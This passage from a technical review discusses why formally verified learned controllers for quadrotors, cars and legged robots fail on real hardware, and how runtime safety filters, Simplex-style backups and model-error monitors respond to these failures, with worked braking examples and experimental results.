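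The result reversed on the real quadrotor, where the plain controller completed the course and the residual controller crashed at both 50 and 100 commands per second. On the real cart, the plain controller balanced the pole steadily, while the residual one made it oscillate. A conventional reinforcement learning controller that had passed the check at 100 commands per second was severely unstable on the cart.

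Cao and colleagues blame the linear part of the residual controller, which relies on an approximate model and does not adapt when the real drone differs from it. Their main evidence is that the residual controller flew better than the plain one in the manufacturer's simulator, where the mismatch was small. This supports their explanation, but they did not measure the mismatch on the real drone. They deployed only the best verified controller of each type at each frequency and do not state the number of flights, so the comparison shows that a verified controller can crash but does not establish how often this happens.

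### Bounding the gap between equations and a simulator

A *simulation-gap function* measures one kind of model mismatch before deployment. Let f(x, u) be the next state according to a simple set of equations, and g(x, u) the next state according to a detailed simulator. The gap function γ must satisfy

|g(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state x and action u, separately for each state variable. It is an error set whose size depends on the state and action. A controller designed to withstand every error up to γ should also be safe in the simulator.

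*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) described the gap between simulation and reality by a single number that holds everywhere with some minimum probability. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap replaced the number with a function in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024). The function can be small wherever the equations are accurate.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, represent γ by a neural network. They run the equations and the simulator from a grid of states and actions, and train the network to output at least the measured difference at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they add

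L₁√(a² + b²) + L₂a + L₃b,

where a and b are the largest distances to the nearest grid state and grid action. L₁ limits how quickly the network's output can change, and L₂ and L₃ limit how quickly the true difference can change with the state and the action. This is a Lipschitz bound, and like Knuth and colleagues, they estimate the unknown constants from samples.

In the Gazebo simulator, a wheeled robot hit an obstacle with a controller designed from the equations alone and reached its target with one designed using the gap function. The published bound is very loose, however. Its formula gives a margin of about 0.20 m, on top of a network output of up to 0.11 m. The total of 0.31 m is more than the 0.3 m the robot can travel along one axis in a time step.

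Real machines and detailed simulators also behave slightly differently on each run. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller based on the 2024 method in a simulator with random effects. The controller collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. They also designed a controller using a new function that bounds the difference between the equations and the simulator's average outcome, and it had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same position.

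The theorem covers only the average path, with a stated probability of about 96%. A robot that hits the left wall in half its runs and the right wall in the other half has an average path down the middle of the corridor. The 1,000 safe runs are therefore better evidence about individual runs than the theorem, though only for one starting position. The result is also hard to reconcile with the published numbers, which allow a position error of about 11 cm per step, while the robot can drive at most 1 cm in that time. No controller could guarantee avoiding obstacles with errors that large.

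All three studies of gap functions tested them only in simulators, and the 2025 and 2026 studies leave tests on real machines to future work. A gap function bounds only the difference between the simulator and the equations, so a certificate for a real robot would also need a bound on the difference between the robot and the simulator.

### Causes of failure and the premises they break

Most of the documented causes make the error premise false. The LiDAR faults, for example, made the network output a different steering angle from the one in the model, so the car moved in a way the proof did not cover. A sensor fault at the start of a run can also make the description premise false.

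Delay also violates the error premise, as in the braking example. He et al. name actuation delay and sensor noise as reasons for the real robot's lower success rate, but do not separate their effects. A certificate may tolerate very little delay. *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026) describes a safety filter for a six-rotor drone that accounts for delay only by adding a margin, and the available margin is used up at a delay of 0.63 ms.

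Computing a command can take longer than the interval between commands. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) reports measured computing times for four versions of a simulated quadrotor's controller, which had to issue a command every 20 ms. The 99th percentile ranged from 32 to 102 ms across the versions. All four completed a 20-second flight when the simulation applied commands instantly, but three failed when it included the measured delays.

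Actuator limits have a similar effect, because the model predicts a force that the motors cannot supply. In the same study, a quadrotor with reduced motor power could not recover from an abrupt manoeuvre. Relaxing the controller's tilt limit only postponed the failure from 3.4 to 6.4 seconds. Some proofs assume that this problem does not occur. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, prove that a learned program can switch freely between certified hover controllers while keeping the multicopter in a safe set, provided that the motor commands never reach their limits. They tested this only in simulation.

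The hardware studies do not isolate friction or wear as a cause of model mismatch, although either could contribute to it. The evidence on friction comes from simulations such as Vamsi and colleagues' racing tests. Wear would also break the error premise, and the error it causes can grow after the engineer has measured it. An error set based on new brakes may be too small for worn ones.

The software on the machine can also differ from the controller in the proof. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), a study of robot control software, concludes that theoretical guarantees "remain uncertain in deployed robotic systems". It notes that engineers lack systematic guidelines for testing controller code and meeting its timing requirements. A programming mistake that changes the commands can push the real motion outside the error set even when the model of the machine is accurate.

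No crash in the hardware studies was traced to a mistake in computing reachable sets. Faster or tighter reachability tools would therefore have prevented these crashes only if engineers had used them to allow for larger errors.

### Use outside the laboratory

The racing car, the wheeled robot and the quadrotors were research machines in controlled settings. The proofs and statistical checks for them used simple equations of motion or conventional simulators, not neural networks trained to predict motion. Shen and Chou used learned dynamics models for a block-pushing arm, and Nath and colleagues used them for rope-moving arms, but neither group measured how often a certificate failed in the hardware runs.

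None of these studies describes a vehicle, aircraft or robot in service in 2025 or 2026 whose collision-avoidance proof relies on learned dynamics. Such a system could still exist, since a manufacturer could use such a proof in a safety case without publishing it.

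## Checks and fallback controllers during operation

Most of the hardware failures came from differences between the real machine and the model in the proof. One response is to leave the learned controller out of the proof, which then covers only a simpler component that engineers trust. This component checks each action during operation and overrides the learned controller while the machine can still recover. The learned controller can then be any size and plan with any learned dynamics model, because neither has to be right for the machine to stay safe.

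### Switching to a verified backup

The *Simplex architecture* combines a high-performance controller, a simple backup controller and a decision module that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. Before operation, engineers compute a *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup provably returns the machine to normal operation without breaking a safety limit. Each control cycle then has these steps:

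1. The learned controller outputs an action.
2. The decision module predicts the states this action could lead to, including the error set.
3. If they all lie in the recovery region, the machine carries out the action.
4. If not, the backup takes over. The machine is still in the recovery region, because the previous action passed the check.
5. The learned controller regains control once the machine is well inside the region. Waiting until then keeps control from flipping back and forth at the edge.

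For the braking car, the backup is full braking, and the recovery region contains every state with d > v²/8. Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s and the module decides every half second. At 18 m from the obstacle, the learned controller may hold its speed, because 13 m will remain at the next decision and the car needs at most 12.5 m to stop. At 13 m, holding speed would leave only 8 m, so the car brakes fully.

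### Changing the action as little as possible

Full braking is a drastic correction for a controller that is only slightly late. A barrier-function filter looks for the permitted action closest to the learned controller's action u_L:

minimise (u − u_L)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh for every error in E.

With h = d − v²/8 and α = 0.5 per second as before, the car's actual deceleration may fall short of the commanded deceleration u by up to 1 m/s². At 10 m/s and 22.5 m from the obstacle, h is 10 m and the car must slow down at 2 m/s² or more, so u must be at least 3 m/s². The filter therefore passes on a command of 4 m/s² from the learned controller but raises a command of 1 m/s² to 3 m/s².

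For many machines this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle. The engineer must already have a valid barrier function, however. A *predictive safety filter* avoids this by searching for a complete backup plan in each cycle. Schoellig and colleagues give its conditions:

- The first action is as close as possible to the learned controller's.
- The predicted states satisfy every constraint for T steps.
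- The last state lies in a *terminal set*, where a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the braking car, this means standing still.

The machine carries out the first action, and the filter plans again. If the filter finds no new plan, the rest of the old one is still safe, provided it allowed for model error. At a distance of 13 m and a speed of 10 m/s, with a decision every half second, the gentlest braking that still leaves a safe plan is about 4.6 m/s², slightly less than full braking.

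The filter has to optimise over T steps, which takes a lot of computation, and for nonlinear dynamics the problem is hard to solve reliably. *Model predictive shielding* needs less computation. It simulates one fixed backup controller from the state that the learned action would lead to, and accepts the action if that run is safe. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) combines a predictive filter that plans ahead with a barrier filter that corrects the latest velocity command, on four-legged and humanoid robots. Its guarantee assumes that the robot follows velocity commands accurately, which is again a premise about error.

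### Comparing each measurement with the prediction

A monitor can test the error premise during operation by checking, after each step, whether the measured state lies in the set m(x, u) + E that the model predicted. *ModelPlex* derives such monitors from a verified model by automatic proof, and they check the machine's motion as well as the controller's commands. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), a deviation triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping the robot. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses monitoring to connect a proof about a simplified model to the Autoware driving software, and tests the connection in simulation.

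On the wet road, a monitor would detect the model's error quickly but too late to prevent the crash. The car starts full braking 13 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The model predicts a speed between 9.4 and 9.6 m/s after 0.1 seconds, but an accurate speedometer shows 9.7 m/s, which corresponds to a deceleration of 3 m/s². The car now needs 15.7 m to stop and has only 12 m left. It is already braking as hard as it can, so no fallback can avoid the collision 1.7 seconds later. A gentle brake test at 1 m/s² beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because the road allows braking of up to 3 m/s².

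*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a fallback can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors, but errors in the model become visible only through their physical effects, after the machine has moved.

The backup must therefore be able to cope with an error nobody has measured yet. Let F be a set that contains every error that could appear between now and the end of the recovery, and let S be the backup's recovery region, computed with F. The learned controller may carry out action u in state x only if

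m(x, u) + e lies in S for every e in F.

Suppose the car may hold its speed v for T seconds until the next check, and its deceleration could turn out to be as low as b. The condition becomes

d > vT + v²/(2b).

A car travelling at v = 10 m/s that starts braking after T = 0.1 s and decelerates at b = 3 m/s² needs 17.7 m to stop. A monitor with data only from dry-road braking does not justify a shorter distance. Monitoring helps most when errors grow gradually, because recent measurements then limit how large the next errors can be, and F can be small.

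### A quadrotor that lost trust in its model

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues tested such a monitor on real quadrotors learning to follow a changing target height (*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, 2017). The vehicles had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The trusted model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and included an unknown extra acceleration that depended on them. The team computed a Hamilton–Jacobi value function V from a bound on this acceleration. The learned controller flew the quadrotor while V was positive. At the edge of the safe set, the backup controller applied the thrust that raised V fastest in the worst case.

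A Gaussian process compares the measured accelerations with the model and gives the probability that the extra acceleration at the current state lies within the bound used to compute V. If this probability falls below a threshold, the backup controller takes over even if V is still positive.

Fisac and colleagues proved a result that explains why intervening early helps. Suppose V is now 0.8. If the error bound is correct in every state where V equals 0.5, the backup can keep V from falling below 0.5, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. The same is true of any other level from 0 to 0.8, so the bound has to be correct at only one of them. If the backup waits until V reaches zero, the bound must be correct in every state where V equals zero.

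In the first experiment, the learned controller started with all weights at zero, so the quadrotor fell. The backup, which used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learned controller could climb by itself, and after 60 it roughly followed the target. The quadrotor never crashed, but the constant interventions slowed learning at first.

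The second experiment replaced the fixed bound with one learned from 10 seconds of flight. The new bound was too optimistic. When measurements came close to its limits, the monitor registered low confidence in it, and the backup kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A model based on 20 seconds of data then gave a more accurate bound, and low confidence no longer triggered interventions.

In the third, a fan on the floor disturbed the flight. Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, although the team had considered its bound of ±2 m/s² conservative. With the monitor, it stayed out of the disturbed air and did not crash.

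This is good evidence that monitoring can keep a machine safe after its assumption about model error has failed. But the fan was a favourable case because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the quadrotor could measure the disturbance while it still had room to climb. A vehicle on the wet road gets no such warning. Fisac and colleagues also used a simplified check that guarantees safety only locally, and they do not report a failure rate over repeated flights.

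Recomputing V took about two seconds in the second experiment. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) avoids this delay on a four-legged robot. Its filter estimates error bounds from the robot's recent motion and passes them, with a laser scan, to a network trained to output V for many obstacle layouts and error bounds. The filter can therefore adapt during operation, but its V is now the network's approximation.

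### A backup that failed on the real robot

The trusted model also needs an error set, because a simple model can leave out a lot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studies a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. It computes recovery regions for two versions of a standard path-following controller, using equations that ignore wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration, without an error set to account for them.

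They then made the main controller fail on purpose. In 4,000 simulated runs that followed the same equations, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m, even though the decision module looked only one 0.05-second step ahead. With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed more than 11 m. The team lengthened the look-ahead so that the backup took over earlier. The table combines their results on circular tracks, for each backup alone and for both together.

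| Look-ahead | Backup interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The longest look-ahead worked, but Jäger and colleagues found it by experiment. It replaces an error set, but there is no proof that it is long enough. If the 70 interventions were independent, zero violations would mean a failure rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. The team suggests adding slip, delay and acceleration limits to the verified model, which would replace this tuning with a certified margin.

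A neural network trained to imitate a human operator also drove an urban test track three times with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Apart from switches at the start and finish, the backup took over once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, out of a control period of 50. The check is fast because the slow part, about 100 minutes of reachability analysis per backup, is done beforehand.

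### Needless interventions and missing actions

An engineer can respond to such failures by widening the error set, but the machine must then be more cautious even in good conditions, like the braking car on a dry road. If the set is wide enough, the filter may find no permitted action. Suppose the set allows for ice, on which a car can decelerate at only 1 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s then needs 50 m to stop. If a parked vehicle comes into view at 40 m, no command satisfies the barrier condition for every error in the set. Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a *soft constraint*, which permits violations but penalizes them heavily. The car brakes hard and will probably stop in time, but the guarantee no longer applies.

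A more conservative filter can add few interventions. In simulations by Givens and colleagues, the conservative filter for the quadrotor intervened in 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for the ordinary one. In their other tasks, the conservative filter's intervention rate exceeded the ordinary filter's by at most half a percentage point.

The number of interventions does not show whether the machine finishes its task. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car with four possible parking spaces. When a wall blocked the learned policy's preferred side, the car did not reach a space in any of 50 runs with a predictive filter that followed only the preferred manoeuvre. In the run they illustrate, it stopped near the wall. With their own filter, which considers all four manoeuvres at once, the car reached a space in 99 of 100 runs and never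 collided. The wall was present in half of those 100 runs.

Engineers can also train the learned controller with the filter active, so that it learns to work within the limits. In *FAITH* (2026), the controller earned less reward and was slightly less safe when trained without the filter active.

### When stopping is not safe

Standstill is a natural terminal set for a car, although fail-safe plans in traffic end in a suitable spot because a car is not safe everywhere it can stop. A walking robot cannot freeze in mid-step, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. For a machine that cannot stop, the engineer has to find another set of states that the backup can maintain, such as a hover or a holding pattern, and prove that the machine can reach it.

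Sometimes a robot can't reach such a state. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches a humanoid robot to a balancing controller when a learned monitor either predicts that the robot can't recover or is too uncertain to tell. Under the strongest simulated pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground on average 0.58 seconds after the monitor became highly confident of a fall. That may be enough time to soften the fall but not to prevent it.

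The backup also fails if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the learned controller. In the hallway tests, for example, a backup that read the same LiDAR would have missed the same reflective walls. Yamaguchi and colleagues rolled a ball through a scene and compared three ways of mapping it. A map made directly from the latest laser points marked only 11% of the occupied cells as occupied, a standard map that builds up confidence over time marked 25%, and their own method marked 98%. With either of the first two maps, a filter could work correctly and still approve a path through an obstacle missing from the map. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a safety filter, along with a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

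### Physical and learned models in the trusted component

Filters based on simple physical models have a mixed record outside simulation. In *“Provably Safe” in the Wild*, a barrier-function filter failed to keep a camera-guided quadrotor safe in 4 of 16 outdoor tests. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone modeled as flying straight at constant speed. When the drone turned into its path, the robot collided with it using a Hamilton–Jacobi filter but avoided it using the study's own filter.

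Learned filters have also worked on real machines. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested one on a car while a person tried to race it around an oval track. The filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (34°), kept the car on the track through a turn the driver had misjudged, and took about 3 milliseconds per decision. However, in a hardware run reported in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the learned barrier value briefly became negative, and only an additional safety distance prevented a collision.

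These tests used different machines and tasks, so their failure rates do not show which kind of model is safer. A learned model can capture effects that a simple one leaves out, such as tyre slip in Vamsi and colleagues' simulated races. But engineers can derive a physical model's error bound from quantities they understand, such as tyre grip and motor power.

Fisac and colleagues' second experiment suggests a way to combine physical and learned bounds. The quadrotor began with a wide physical bound, and the learned model later gave it more room to fly. The first learned bound was wrong, but the monitor detected the error while the backup controller could still recover the quadrotor. A filter that adopts a learned error set also needs enough room to recover if that set proves too small.
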